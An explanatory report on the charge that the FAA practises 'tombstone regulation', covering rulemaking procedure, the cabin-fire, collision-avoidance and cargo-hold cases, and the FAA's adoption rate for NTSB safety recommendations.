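# Tombstone regulation and proactive safety in aviation rulemaking

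## What does it mean to call aviation regulation "tombstone regulation"?

Tombstone regulation is the practice of making safety rules only after fatal accidents. The phrase is used mostly about aviation in the United States, where critics have long called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces air safety rules, a "tombstone agency". The best-known version of the charge comes from Mary Schiavo, who in 1996 was Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, responsible for auditing and investigating the department and the FAA within it. She testified under oath on 25 June 1996, six weeks after a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. She said FAA officials had earned the nickname by waiting for "major loss of life" before making any changes to improve safety (House Subcommittee on Aviation, *Aviation Safety*,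 1996).

Schiavo added that she had not made the name up, and she was right. The etymologist Barry Popik, in *Tombstone Agency*, traced it to an October 1977 newspaper interview with James B. King, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that investigates accidents. King was talking about the NTSB itself and wondering whether it had to wait for an accident. Two years later, the Washington Monthly described the FAA's habit as the "blood-on-the-runway" approach. In a 1996 column, *FAA Recommendations*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader quoted an unnamed NTSB official on the FAA's "tombstone imperative". He also accused the press of a "tombstone mentality" because reporters looked into airlines only after crashes. By 2007, a writer in *Time* was applying the term to the Food and Drug Administration. If food regulators and newspapers also wait for deaths,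 the cause is unlikely to be only something specific to the FAA.

### Who does what

The FAA makes the rules. The NTSB investigates accidents and issues safety recommendations, which are formal requests for a specific change, but it cannot make anyone comply. "We regulate by raised eyebrows," its vice chairman, Elwood Driver, told the Washington Monthly. The two roles are separate because an agency that both enforced the rules and investigated crashes would have to judge its own performance.

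The two agencies also work to different standards. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported in 2025 that the NTSB need not consider what its recommendations would cost, while the FAA must show that the benefits of any economically significant rule justify its costs. Michael Huerta, a former head of the FAA, told the publication that this difference creates "tension" between the agencies. The FAA's rejection of a recommendation does not by itself prove negligence, because the FAA had to weigh costs that the NTSB could leave aside.

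Congress can overrule the FAA's judgement by ordering a rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) that a mandate from Congress obliges the FAA to start work on a rule, while an NTSB recommendation obliges it only to study the matter and decide. Some statutes take effect whether or not the FAA ever writes a rule. A mandate does not guarantee a prompt start, however. Of the mandated projects that GAO examined, the FAA began about 60 per cent within six months but took at least five years to begin a quarter.

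### How a rule is made

According to an undated FAA flow chart, work on a rule can start with a mandate from Congress, an NTSB recommendation, a petition or an "emerging risk". Anyone may petition, but the eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures* (2000), the FAA's rules on rulemaking, require petitioners to supply the wording of the proposed rule and explain why it would be in the public interest. Section 106 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the federal law on transport, then gives the FAA six months to dismiss the petition, announce that it intends to dismiss it, or publish a proposal.

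Before drafting a rule, the FAA often asks an advisory committee what it should contain. The standing committee has members from industry, aviation associations and consumer groups, so the companies a rule would bind help shape it from the start. If the FAA accepts the committee's advice, it usually publishes a proposed rule. The process runs as follows, with times from the FAA's chart, which labels the 36-month total "optimal".

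| Stage | What happens | Planned time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The FAA ranks the project against others and may consult a committee | 3 to 24 months, not counted in the 36 |
| Drafting | Staff write the proposed rule and estimate its costs and benefits | 9 to 12 months |
| First review | The Secretary of Transportation's office and the White House budget office examine the draft | 4.5 months |
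| Comment | The FAA publishes the proposed rule and anyone may respond | About 3 months |
| Revision | Staff answer the comments and write the final rule | 11.5 months |
| Second review | The same two offices examine the final text | 4.5 months |
| Compliance | Airlines and manufacturers make the change | Set by each rule |

Congress has tried to speed up parts of this process. Since 1996 the FAA has had 16 months from the close of comments to issue a final rule or take other final action. Under current law the Secretary has 30 days, rather than the 45 on the chart, to approve a major rule or return it with comments. If the Secretary does neither, the rule is considered approved. The FAA must also send Congress a list twice a year of the deadlines it has missed. Deadlines alone did little at first. GAO found that the FAA had exceeded the 16-month limit in more than half of its projects since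 Congress imposed it.

The process can move quickly when the leadership wants it to. In December 1994 the government committed to bringing small commuter airlines closer to the standards of the large carriers. A timeline in Alaska Legislature papers shows a proposed rule in March 1995, the end of comments in June and a final rule in December, a year to the day after the commitment. The airlines then had until March 1997 to complete their recertification, so even in this fast case passengers got the rule's full protection more than two years after the decision to write it.

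In a safety emergency, the FAA may also act faster by issuing a final rule without asking for comments first. If the rule normally needs the Secretary's approval, the FAA can issue it without that approval, but must withdraw it if the Secretary objects within five working days.

The FAA most often handles a specific defect with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in one type of aircraft or part. A directive might require the owners of one model to replace a latch, whereas a general rule might require every airliner to carry a certain device. A directive is still legally a rule, and the FAA normally publishes it for comment. But the conference report on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996) classed directives among the routine actions that need no approval from the Department of Transportation, which removes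 one of the slower steps.

This matters when critics or defenders blame slow rulemaking. In June 1972 a badly designed latch let a cargo door blow off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Most of the controls failed, but the captain landed safely. The NTSB identified the latch and urged the FAA to require a correction on every DC-10. According to the Washington Monthly, the FAA could have issued a directive but settled for a "gentlemen's agreement" in which the manufacturer promised to modify the aircraft. A Turkish Airlines DC-10 that left Paris in March 1974 still lacked the modification. Its door blew off and 346 people died. Slow rulemaking cannot explain the crash, since the FAA chose not to issue a directive, which would have been faster.

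### The duty to promote aviation

Critics have often attributed such choices to the FAA's "dual mandate". Congress set up the agency in 1958 both to regulate air safety and to promote aviation. Schiavo told the House Subcommittee on Aviation that this combination had corrupted the FAA's judgement. Her main example was a letter from the early 1990s in which, she testified, the head of the FAA asked that her office stop investigating counterfeit aircraft parts because the agency had to promote aviation. Bud Shuster, who chaired the full committee, thought the subject "a red herring" because the law already made safety the FAA's prime mission.

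Congress changed the law in October 1996. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49* show exactly what it did to the list of considerations that the head of the FAA must weigh:

- It added a new first item, which makes safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce.
- It cut the words "its development and" from a duty to regulate in the way that "best promotes its development and safety".
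- It replaced "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" with "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology".

Congress removed "promoting" but kept the existing words "encouraging and developing". The House had also wanted to remove the language of promotion from a neighbouring section, but the negotiators preferred the Senate's milder text, which added a duty to encourage safety. The heading of that section still begins "Promotion of civil aeronautics".

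Members of Congress described the result very differently. Senator Ron Wyden said in the Congressional Record that the bill eliminated the dual mandate and made safety paramount. In the conference report from the U.S. House of Representatives, the negotiators wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's "current organization or functions" and wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. Schiavo had warned three months earlier that deleting the word would be "a simple word fix" and that the agency needed a change of culture. Because Congress changed the wording but deliberately left the agency's work unchanged, comparing the FAA before and after 1996 cannot settle whether the duty to promote aviation ever slowed its rulemaking.

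Some confusion about the FAA's mandate persists. The Air Current reported that an FAA employee who oversaw Boeing agreed at an NTSB hearing in August 2024 that the agency had a dual mandate. The same article cites a clause about helping airlines "to earn adequate profits" as part of the FAA's task, but in the U.S. Code that clause guides the Secretary of Transportation's economic regulation of airlines. The FAA's safety duties are in a separate subsection, which does not mention profits.

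### Three claims in one slogan

The term "tombstone regulation" combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that regulators make rules only after people die (trigger), that the rules come late even after deaths (delay), and that the hazard was known beforehand (neglect).

The claim that deaths trigger rules has to be about practice, because nothing in the procedure requires a death. The FAA can act on a petition or an emerging risk. It also writes "special conditions", which are rules for a single new aircraft design with an unusual feature that existing standards do not cover. These rules are made in advance, so the claim is false if taken literally. A run of proposals that sat idle for years and then moved within weeks of a crash would support it as a claim about general rules, while rules with no fatal accident behind them would count against it. The date work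 began matters more than the publication date, because a crash may happen to precede a rule that the FAA had already been drafting for years. GAO found that highly publicised accidents add to the FAA's priorities and rearrange them, which supports the weaker claim that deaths move a project up the queue. Huerta told The Air Current that estimating a rule's benefits is "easier when you're looking backwards", which is one reason deaths might have this effect.

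Delay is the easiest of the three to measure, as long as one specifies whether it runs from the accident to the start of work, from the start of work to the final rule, or from the final rule to compliance. For 29 significant rules that the FAA completed between 1995 and 2000, GAO found a median of two and a half years from the formal start to the final rule, and six of the rules took ten years or more. For NTSB recommendations, the wait before work started was often longer. The FAA began work within six months on about a third of them, but took at least five years to begin on another third. The sample had only 12 recommendations, all of which eventually led to a rulemaking project, so these figures leave out any that the FAA never took up. In two of GAO's cases, summarised in AINonline's *GAO* (2007), the FAA responded within a month to a recommendation on flight recorders for the Boeing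 737 and took more than seven years to respond to one on child seats.

The FAA may not be unusually slow. GAO found that its median time from the close of comments to the final rule, about 15 months, was similar to that of four other federal regulators. Reorganisation did not help. In 1998 the FAA set itself a target of 450 days for producing a proposed rule. The share of projects that met this standard fell from 47 per cent in the three years before the reform to 19 per cent in the three years after.

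Neglect is the most serious accusation and probably the hardest to establish fairly. Evidence of neglect would be a document from before the accident, such as a recommendation, an incident report or a study, that identifies the same hazard and a workable remedy. If investigators learned something new from the accident, that would count against the accusation. With hindsight, someone can usually find a warning in a large agency's files that resembles the latest crash, so a fair test would also count the similar warnings that no crash followed. Schiavo told the House Subcommittee on Aviation that the NTSB had named the FAA as a cause or contributing factor in 241 accidents between 1983 and 1995, with 970 deaths. That figure does not separate accidents linked to missing rules from those linked to poor inspection, and much of her testimony was about inspection.

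Two cases show that one claim can hold where another does not. In the early 1970s the NTSB repeatedly urged the FAA to require a device that warns pilots when they are flying too low. The FAA replied in 1973 that the system was not yet perfected and would cost $11,000 per aircraft. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA adopted the rule two weeks later. The Washington Monthly, in a critical account of the case, reported that pressure from the airlines delayed compliance by two years. The trigger and neglect claims both fit this case well, but the delay claim fits only the compliance period, because the FAA adopted the rule so soon after the crash.

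The other case is the crash of a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop, near Moscow in November 2005, which killed eight people. Russia required flight recorders on such aircraft and the United States did not. The Air Current reported that the recorder data showed the published minimum speeds for flying in icy conditions to be too low. Investigators of several earlier Caravan crashes had missed this. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations, and regulators and Cessna acted on them promptly. The case fits the trigger claim because deaths came before the change, but there was little delay and, on the minimum speeds, not much neglect. It leaves open whether failing to require recorders was neglect, since a regulator that does not require them will know less about what is dangerous.

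The alternative is proactive safety, which means finding and reducing a hazard before it causes a fatal accident. It requires evidence from sources other than wreckage, such as near misses, inspections or flight data, and someone willing to impose a cost when there are no victims. It can also respond to a failure that has already happened but killed nobody. In 1972, an American Airlines captain landed a damaged DC-10 without any deaths, and the NTSB learned which latch had failed. An order to replace that latch on every DC-10 would have been proactive safety.

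## How well does the history of accidents and rules support the charge?

Cabin fires, midair collisions and cargo-hold fires are good test cases for the charge because the early warnings, the deaths and the FAA's response can be dated for each. The table compares them with the low-altitude warning device that the FAA required in 1974.

| Hazard | Early evidence | Accident before the rule | Final rule | Full compliance |
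|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying into the ground | NTSB advice by 1973 | Near Dulles, December 1974: 92 deaths | December 1974 | Delayed two years under airline pressure |
| Fire in the cabin | Virginia, 1961: 77 deaths | Air Canada 797, June 1983: 23 deaths | October 1984 (seat cushions) | November 1987 |
| Collision in midair | Grand Canyon, 1956: 128 deaths | San Diego, 1978: 144 deaths; Cerritos, 1986: 82 deaths | January 1989 | End of 1993 |
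| Fire in the cargo hold | Riyadh, 1980: 301 deaths | ValuJet 592, May 1996: 110 deaths | February 1998 | March 2001 |

Three of these hazards had killed many people years before the accident that led to the rule. Deaths alone were therefore not enough to produce a rule, and the later accidents must have differed in some other way.

### Air Canada 797 and cabin fires

On 2 June 1983 a fire broke out in the rear lavatory of an Air Canada DC-9 flying from Dallas to Toronto. The fire burned for almost 15 minutes before anyone noticed smoke, according to the FAA's account of the accident, *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*. The crew then told the captain that the fire seemed to be easing, and he delayed his descent. By the time he landed near Cincinnati, the smoke was so thick that passengers had to feel their way along the seatbacks. Some found an exit only because they had memorised how many rows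 away it was. Between 60 and 90 seconds after the doors opened, a flash fire swept the cabin. Twenty-three of the 41 passengers died.

Investigators had seen this kind of accident before. The Washington Monthly reported that when an airliner crashed in Virginia in 1961, all 79 people on board survived the impact, but 77 then died of carbon monoxide poisoning. In 1973 a fire in the rear lavatory of a Varig Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people near Paris. After that fire and three others, the NTSB recommended in 1973 and 1974 that airliners have smoke detectors in lavatories and automatic extinguishers in the waste bins there. The FAA ordered airlines to inspect the bins regularly but required neither device until after the Air Canada fire.

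This looks like neglect, since the NTSB had identified both the hazard and a remedy about ten years earlier. But the Air Canada aircraft already had an automatic extinguisher in its waste bin, which made no difference because the fire started elsewhere. The aircraft was also equipped under Canadian regulations, so an FAA order to American airlines would have protected its passengers only if Canada had adopted the same rule. Even so, a lavatory smoke detector could have given the crew several more minutes to land.

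The FAA moved quickly after the accident, proposing fire-resistant seat cushions and emergency lighting near the floor in 1983 and making the cushion rule final in October 1984. The FAA's *Improvements to Aircraft Survivability* (2022) reports that airlines replaced 650,000 cushions, and that the new ones gave passengers 40 to 60 more seconds to escape in tests. It also gives the FAA's estimate that floor lighting could speed up evacuation by 20 per cent in heavy smoke. Airlines also had 18 months to install lavatory smoke detectors.

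The FAA could act so fast because much of the work was already under way. By 1979 it had a programme for fire-testing cabin materials inside an old Air Force fuselage, and an advisory committee was studying fires after crashes. Critics saw the committee as a delaying tactic, because aircraft manufacturers had suggested it after persuading the FAA that existing technology could not meet strict standards. The Air Canada fire seems to have turned existing research into rules, which fits the weaker version of the trigger claim, that deaths raise a project's priority.

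The changes reached some parts of the cabin much later than others. A new standard for ceilings, walls and overhead bins applied in full only to aircraft built after August 1990. The FAA did not require airlines to refit older aircraft by a set date. Airlines had to install the better materials in those aircraft only when they carried out a major refurbishment.

### Collision-avoidance equipment after San Diego and Cerritos

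The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is cockpit equipment that works independently of air traffic controllers. Once a second it sends a signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply, usually with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS uses the replies to estimate how soon another aircraft will come dangerously close. The pilot first gets a traffic warning 20 to 48 seconds ahead. If the danger grows, the pilot then gets an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the equipment, the two units coordinate so that the pilots do not both climb or both descend.

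Interest in a collision avoidance system followed the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). Engineers explored various approaches until 1974, when the FAA chose one that used the transponders aircraft already carried. On 25 September 1978, a Boeing 727 and a small Cessna collided near San Diego (Flight Safety Foundation). The FAA expanded its programme but did not yet require any equipment. The Washington Monthly explained in 1979 that pilots wanted a system in the cockpit, while controllers, who were FAA employees, wanted one on the ground. The FAA did not settle the dispute and expected to have a system ready by the mid-1980s.

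Eight years after San Diego, a small aircraft and an AeroMexico airliner hit each other over Cerritos, California. The 1986 accident cost 82 lives, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA proposed a TCAS requirement in August 1987, and that December Congress mandated TCAS for airliners with more than 30 seats. Kuchar and Drumm say that Cerritos prompted the law, but the law's findings, quoted in the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), cite the number of near collisions and do not mention Cerritos. The final rule of January 1989 set a deadline of 30 December 1991, which a later law extended to the end of 1993. In April 2002, Aviation Today (2002) reported that the FAA was still only proposing a requirement for cargo airlines.

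The long wait is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears. A regulator cannot require a device that does not work, and pilots may learn to ignore a collision alarm that often goes off for no reason. Before the rule became final, United Airlines flew two aircraft equipped with TCAS for 2,066 hours and recorded 933 traffic warnings and 68 instructions to climb or descend. Many commenters on the proposal wanted the FAA to wait until it had analysed such trials. TCAS also cannot give an instruction to avoid an aircraft whose transponder does not report altitude, so the FAA had to require altitude-reporting transponders around major airports, which it did in June 1988.

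The FAA also had trouble showing that the equipment was worth its price, because airliners rarely collided. From two recent collisions, it estimated that between two and seven would occur over the next 15 years. Preventing them would be worth between $207 million and $724 million, or about $103 million per collision. Equipping the airliners would cost $563 million, so the rule would pay for itself only if it prevented at least six collisions. The FAA noted that Congress had already settled the matter by ordering the rule. Without that order, this calculation might well have stalled the proposal.

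Kuchar and Drumm found that the rate of midair collisions involving jet airliners had fallen by a factor of ten since 1970, while flying hours had more than quadrupled. They wrote that TCAS had prevented several catastrophic accidents, although they also credited better surveillance and procedures for the decline. Their employer, Lincoln Laboratory, had helped develop TCAS.

### ValuJet 592 and cargo-hold fires

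Many airliners of the 1980s had Class D cargo holds, which had no smoke detector and no extinguisher. A fire was meant to use up the oxygen in the tightly sealed hold and die down, while a fire-resistant lining kept it from spreading. The original 1952 standard called for detectors, but regulators soon dropped the requirement. Manufacturers then built much larger holds than the regulators had expected. According to the FAA's *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes* (1998), a large or half-empty hold could contain enough air for a fire to burn through the lining, after which it would have all the air it needed to keep burning.

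In August 1980 a fire that probably began in a cargo hold killed all 301 people aboard a Saudi Arabian Airlines plane at Riyadh. The NTSB asked the FAA to review such holds, and FAA tests in 1983 showed that the existing standard did not ensure that linings would withstand a realistic fire. In 1986 the FAA required stronger linings but rejected smoke detectors, which the NTSB had urged in its comments on the proposal. The NTSB still accepted the rule as an adequate response to its recommendation, as its chairman acknowledged to Congress (Hall (1997), in *Testimony of Jim Hall, Chairman*).

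Another warning came in February 1988, when a shipment of hydrogen peroxide that nobody had declared as hazardous leaked in the hold of an American Airlines jet and started a fire. The cabin floor grew hot and soft before the pilots landed at Nashville, and all 126 people on board got out safely. The NTSB then recommended detectors and extinguishers for every Class D hold. The FAA refused in August 1993. It did not believe that detectors would add much protection, and its economic analysis had found the cost too high for the expected benefit.

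On 11 May 1996 ValuJet 592 left Miami with five boxes of oxygen generators in a Class D hold, a type sealed to starve any fire of oxygen. The generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks, become very hot when activated. Workers at a maintenance contractor had packed them without safety caps and labelled them as empty. At least one went off and set fire to the cargo around it, and the generators then fed the fire with oxygen. The aircraft crashed about ten minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

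In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the head of the FAA, the NTSB concluded that the ValuJet aircraft would probably not have crashed if the FAA had followed the board's 1988 advice. It listed the FAA's failure to require detectors and extinguishers among the probable causes, alongside failures by ValuJet and its contractor. The FAA is more cautious about the remedy in *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*, its page on the accident. It accepts the widespread view that a detector could have prevented the crash, because the pilots might have stayed on the ground or turned back sooner, but doubts that an extinguishing system could have controlled a fire with its own supply of oxygen.

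The FAA's best defence is that such fires seldom became disasters. Of the 16 in-flight fires it counted in Class D holds worldwide over 20 years, only four caused casualties or substantial damage. The ValuJet shipment was also already illegal. But the Nashville fire had shown that people shipped dangerous goods despite the ban. Standards for holds with detectors and extinguishers had existed since 1946, and many aircraft already met them. The NTSB had identified the hazard and a workable remedy eight years before ValuJet, which makes this the clearest case of neglect among the three.

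Other organisations also acted only after the crash. Within two weeks, another agency in the Department of Transportation banned oxygen generators from passenger aircraft. The airlines promised to install detectors voluntarily. Even the NTSB added its old recommendations to its "Most Wanted List" only after ValuJet. Media attention had increased by then, according to the NTSB's *Airplane Cargo Compartment Fires*. The FAA proposed a rule in June 1997, made it final in February 1998 and gave airlines three years to comply. The airlines refitted more than 3,400 aircraft at a cost of $300 million, according to AviationPros' *ValuJet Crash Spur Safety Changes*.

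The crash also changed the FAA's cost-benefit estimate. For aircraft already in service, the agency now put the rule's benefit at $230 million and its cost at $193 million, both in present value (what future sums are worth today). It based the benefit partly on 523 deaths in past fires, including the 110 on ValuJet. Scaling the benefit to the other 413 deaths gives about $182 million, which is less than the cost. This is a rough calculation, and the FAA argued that the rule had other benefits it had not counted. But the calculation suggests that the ValuJet deaths alone may have raised the estimated benefit above the cost.

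### FAA activity before and after six crashes

Critics who cite individual cases can be accused of choosing the worst ones. Lutte and Bowen (2000), in *The FAA*, tried to avoid this by studying every accident between 1988 and 1999 in which a scheduled US airline lost an aircraft and at least 100 people died. They compared the FAA's activity in the 12 months before each of these six accidents with its activity in the 12 months after.

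The researchers counted activities of 16 kinds, including proposed and final rules, inspections, fines and warning letters. They asked airline safety staff, pilots, FAA inspectors, NTSB investigators and academics how much each kind improved safety. An accident's "safety activity rating" is the average of the counts, weighted by these answers. The table shows the change in this rating and the change in the number of rules.

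| Accident | Place | Change in rating | Change in final rules | Change in proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan Am 103, 1988 | Scotland | −11.5% | +3 | +1 |
| United 232, 1989 | Iowa | +29.6% | +6 | −1 |
| USAir 427, 1994 | Pennsylvania | +4.9% | +2 | −2 |
| American 965, 1995 | Colombia | −9.9% | +4 | +3 |
| ValuJet 592, 1996 | Florida | +267.6% | +5 | +1 |
| TWA 800, 1996 | New York | +45.2% | −5 | −1 |

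The rating rose after all four crashes in the United States and fell after both crashes abroad. Lutte and Bowen concluded that the increases supported the "tombstone agency" reputation.

The rating mostly measures inspections, which weakens the conclusion. After ValuJet, one type of maintenance inspection rose by 953 while final rules rose by five, and the rating's weights are too similar to offset that difference. Final rules increased after five of the six crashes, including both foreign ones, but many of them must have been in preparation beforehand, since the FAA usually took years to finish a rule. Proposed rules are a better sign of a new response. They rose by four in total after the two foreign crashes and fell by three after the four American ones, the reverse of the pattern in the rating.

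Six cases are also very few. If location made no difference, there would be a one in 15 chance that the two decreases would both fall on the two foreign crashes. Those crashes also differed from the rest in type, since one was a terrorist bombing and the other a flight into a mountain. The ValuJet and TWA crashes were about two months apart, so their comparison periods largely overlap, yet final rules rose by five in one case and fell by five in the other. Lutte and Bowen also did not look at years without a major crash, which would have shown how much the counts vary anyway. The study is reasonable evidence that inspectors get busier after a domestic disaster, but it does not show that the FAA waits for one before writing rules.

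### Rules made without a crash

FAA orders that were not prompted by deaths are easy to find. According to the FAA's chronology for 1997, part of a wing flap fell off a Delta Boeing 767 near Dallas on 27 March, and the aircraft landed without any injuries. Six days later the FAA ordered flap inspections on all 767s that had flown more than a certain amount. In April it ordered inspections of engine bearings on five Boeing 777s, after bearings had failed on two British aircraft. Also that month, the tail of a helicopter reportedly broke off over New York, killing one person, and the FAA ordered inspections ten days later. In these examples, the FAA responded to a harmless failure at least as fast as to a fatal one.

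Some requirements apply before an accident has happened. The design standards for airliners require manufacturers to analyse how an aircraft's systems could fail and to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. Special conditions serve a similar purpose for novel designs. Past accidents have informed these standards, but the standards also cover hazards that have not yet caused an accident.

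Directives are narrow, and design standards mainly affect aircraft that nobody has bought yet. But the collision-avoidance and cargo-hold rules each required airlines to install new equipment on about 3,000 aircraft they already owned. The charge may therefore be fairest for expensive changes to the existing fleet, where opponents are organised and airlines must pay at once.

The history of aerosol cans fits this explanation. Manufacturers had replaced the non-flammable gases in consumer spray cans with propane and butane, and passengers carried the cans in their luggage. FAA tests reported in 1989 showed that a can in a burning suitcase could explode and break open the lining of a Class D hold. The tests were a good example of proactive safety because no accident had yet happened this way, but the FAA still refused to require detectors in 1993. After an accident with a different cause, it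 used the finding to justify the 1998 rule.

### The selection problem

A history that starts from crashes makes a regulator's record look worse than it is, because it leaves out the rules that prevented accidents. Suppose a regulator learns of 100 hazards, fixes 90 in time and misses ten, each of which later causes a fatal crash and then a rule. Anyone who starts from the crashes will find that every rule came after deaths, and will miss the 90 hazards that were fixed in time. The Air Canada and ValuJet histories start from crashes, and so does the study by Lutte and Bowen.

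The same problem affects the companies that would have to pay. The Washington Monthly wrote that airlines had little reason to buy safer cabin materials on their own because "accidents prevented don't show up on a balance sheet." Regulators do not automatically get credit for early rules either, and they should not, because some of those rules may have prevented no accidents.

Cargo holds offer one way around the problem, because similar dangers can be compared with and without protection. In the decade before the 1998 rule, the FAA knew of at least four fires in holds that had detectors and extinguishers, a rate roughly similar to that in Class D holds, which had neither. It knew of no deaths from any fire that began in a protected hold. Four fires are a small sample, but they are direct evidence of accidents that might have happened and did not. A full test of the charge would need a list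 of every hazard the FAA knew about, including those it fixed early, and the accident record cannot provide one.

### How the three claims fare

The claim that only deaths trigger rules is false in general, but it describes the major equipment rules in these cases fairly well. The accidents that led directly to rules also all happened in or over the United States, when a remedy was ready or nearly ready. The fires near Paris and at Riyadh happened abroad, and regulators had no finished device to require at the time of the San Diego collision. There are too few cases to establish a pattern, but these two factors help explain why some disasters led to rules and others with more deaths did not.

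Once an accident has happened, the FAA acts faster than its reputation suggests. It issued the first cabin-fire rules 16 months after the Air Canada fire, the cargo-hold rule 21 months after ValuJet and the collision-avoidance (TCAS) rule a little over two years after Cerritos. None of these is slow by the standards of federal rulemaking. Most of the delay came before the accidents. For example, the final cargo-hold rule came more than nine years after the NTSB's 1988 advice. Airlines then had about three years to comply with the seat-cushion and cargo-hold rules, and nearly five to comply with the TCAS rule.

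The evidence of neglect varies most from case to case. It is strong on cargo holds, where the FAA turned down an existing remedy after a near-disaster, and fairly strong on lavatory smoke detectors. It is weak on midair collisions, at least until the 1980s, because the equipment the FAA might have required was still in development. The FAA can still be blamed for failing to settle the argument between pilots and controllers.

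## How often, and how quickly, does the FAA adopt the NTSB's recommendations?

The FAA eventually adopts most of the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB usually cites an adoption rate of 82 per cent, but that covers every form of transport and every recipient since 1967. The rate for the FAA alone is probably lower, and some changes that need new regulations or equipment have taken well over ten years.

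### From issue to closure

The NTSB can issue a recommendation at any point in an investigation, or after a wider safety study. It addresses the recommendation to whoever can best fix the problem, which in aviation is usually the FAA but may be a manufacturer or an airline. According to the FAA's database of this correspondence, the recipient must formally reply, stating what it will do and why. Federal law gives the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, 90 days to reply. The NTSB then assigns the recommendation a status, which it revises as events develop. The table lists the main statuses, from the NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

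| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | The NTSB has issued the recommendation and has no reply yet |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the NTSB asked, or something equivalent |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB wants it to think again |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the NTSB asked, or something equivalent |
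| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient will not act, and the NTSB sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the NTSB that it should not or need not act |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation has replaced this one |

An "acceptable" rating on an open recommendation means only that the NTSB accepts the FAA's plan, which may take years to carry out. Superseding a recommendation also makes the delay look shorter than it is, because the replacement has a new date for the same hazard. The NTSB causes some of the wait by taking time to tell agencies whether their plans are acceptable, though GAO found in 2013 that automation had cut this time by about three months.

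If the FAA does not act on a recommendation, the NTSB can repeat it in the report on a later accident. In 2016, after a charter jet crash in Akron, Ohio, that killed nine people, the NTSB asked the FAA to make all charter operators adopt a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and reducing hazards. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* records that the board repeated the request after seven more fatal accidents, which killed 39 people. The FAA had concluded that such a system could have helped in most of the seven. It issued the rule in 2024, eight years after the request, whereas the single ValuJet crash had led to the cargo-hold rule in under two years.

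From 1990 the NTSB also published a Most Wanted List of the improvements it considered most urgent. It chose issues partly by whether "the climate is ripe for change", so the list reflected public attention as well as being meant to attract it. That may be why the NTSB added the cargo-hold recommendations only after the ValuJet crash. The NTSB (2023) retired the list at the end of 2023. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the list had worked well, especially before social media, but that the board could campaign more nimbly without it. By then the list was achieving little in aviation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB*, none of the eight recommendations from the 2021–2022 list that the board counted as closed concerned aviation. Nineteen aviation recommendations remained open, seven of them with an unacceptable response.

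### The share that the FAA accepts

The 82 per cent appears in the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, which counts more than 15,600 recommendations since 1967. AIN's *NTSB* (2007) reported the same percentage almost 20 years earlier. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows that the rate never changed by more than half a percentage point from one year to the next between 1988 and 2008.

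A cumulative acceptance rate changes slowly. If acceptance of the newest tenth of all recommendations fell by 20 percentage points, the cumulative rate would fall by only two. The Washington Monthly made a similar complaint in 1979, when the FAA's cumulative rate was 72 per cent, noting that 56 of the 71 aviation recommendations from 1977 were still awaiting FAA action in the middle of 1978. That comparison is biased against the FAA, which had had at most 18 months to act on them.

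*Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, gives the best recent figures for the FAA alone, based on the NTSB's records from 2000 onwards. It counts 1,396 recommendations to the FAA over about 25 years. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash, and 187 were still open. The NTSB presumably closed most of the rest as acceptable. The rest make up a little over 60 per cent of the total, or about 70 per cent of those no longer open. The share on which the FAA took acceptable action may be somewhat higher, because it had done so on some recommendations before the NTSB replaced them.

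Other estimates differ mainly in how long the FAA had to act and what counted as success. GAO looked at significant recommendations made between 1990 and 1994 by the NTSB, the department's inspector general and GAO itself. By October 1995 the FAA had implemented 64 per cent of them, although some were less than two years old. According to an FAA fact sheet quoted by the journalist Dan Pimentel in *Flying* magazine, the FAA and the NTSB "agree on a course of action" about 80 per cent of the time, but the FAA may agree to an action long before taking it.

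A single year can look much worse. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable in 2025 and six as unacceptable, which was half of its unacceptable closures across all forms of transport. Annual counts need care, however, because the NTSB's published figures differ. The same report gives 113 acceptable closures for all recipients in 2025, while the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page gives 67.

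The aviation backlog has shrunk slightly over two decades. The NTSB had 335 open aviation recommendations at the end of 2006 and 300 on 30 September 2025, while its total for all forms of transport rose from 989 to 1,143. At the end of 2025, 60 recommendations to the FAA were open with an unacceptable response. Another 50 recommendations, not included in these counts, followed the investigation of the 2025 Washington collision (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

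### Why the average hides the slow cases

The NTSB says only that closing a recommendation "usually takes several years", but the figures from Featherston and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The NTSB sent the FAA about 56 recommendations a year in the early 2000s, so the 187 open ones equal a little over three years of recommendations. If the backlog is roughly stable, a recommendation stays open for about that long on average. The average would be longer if the NTSB now issues fewer recommendations a year.

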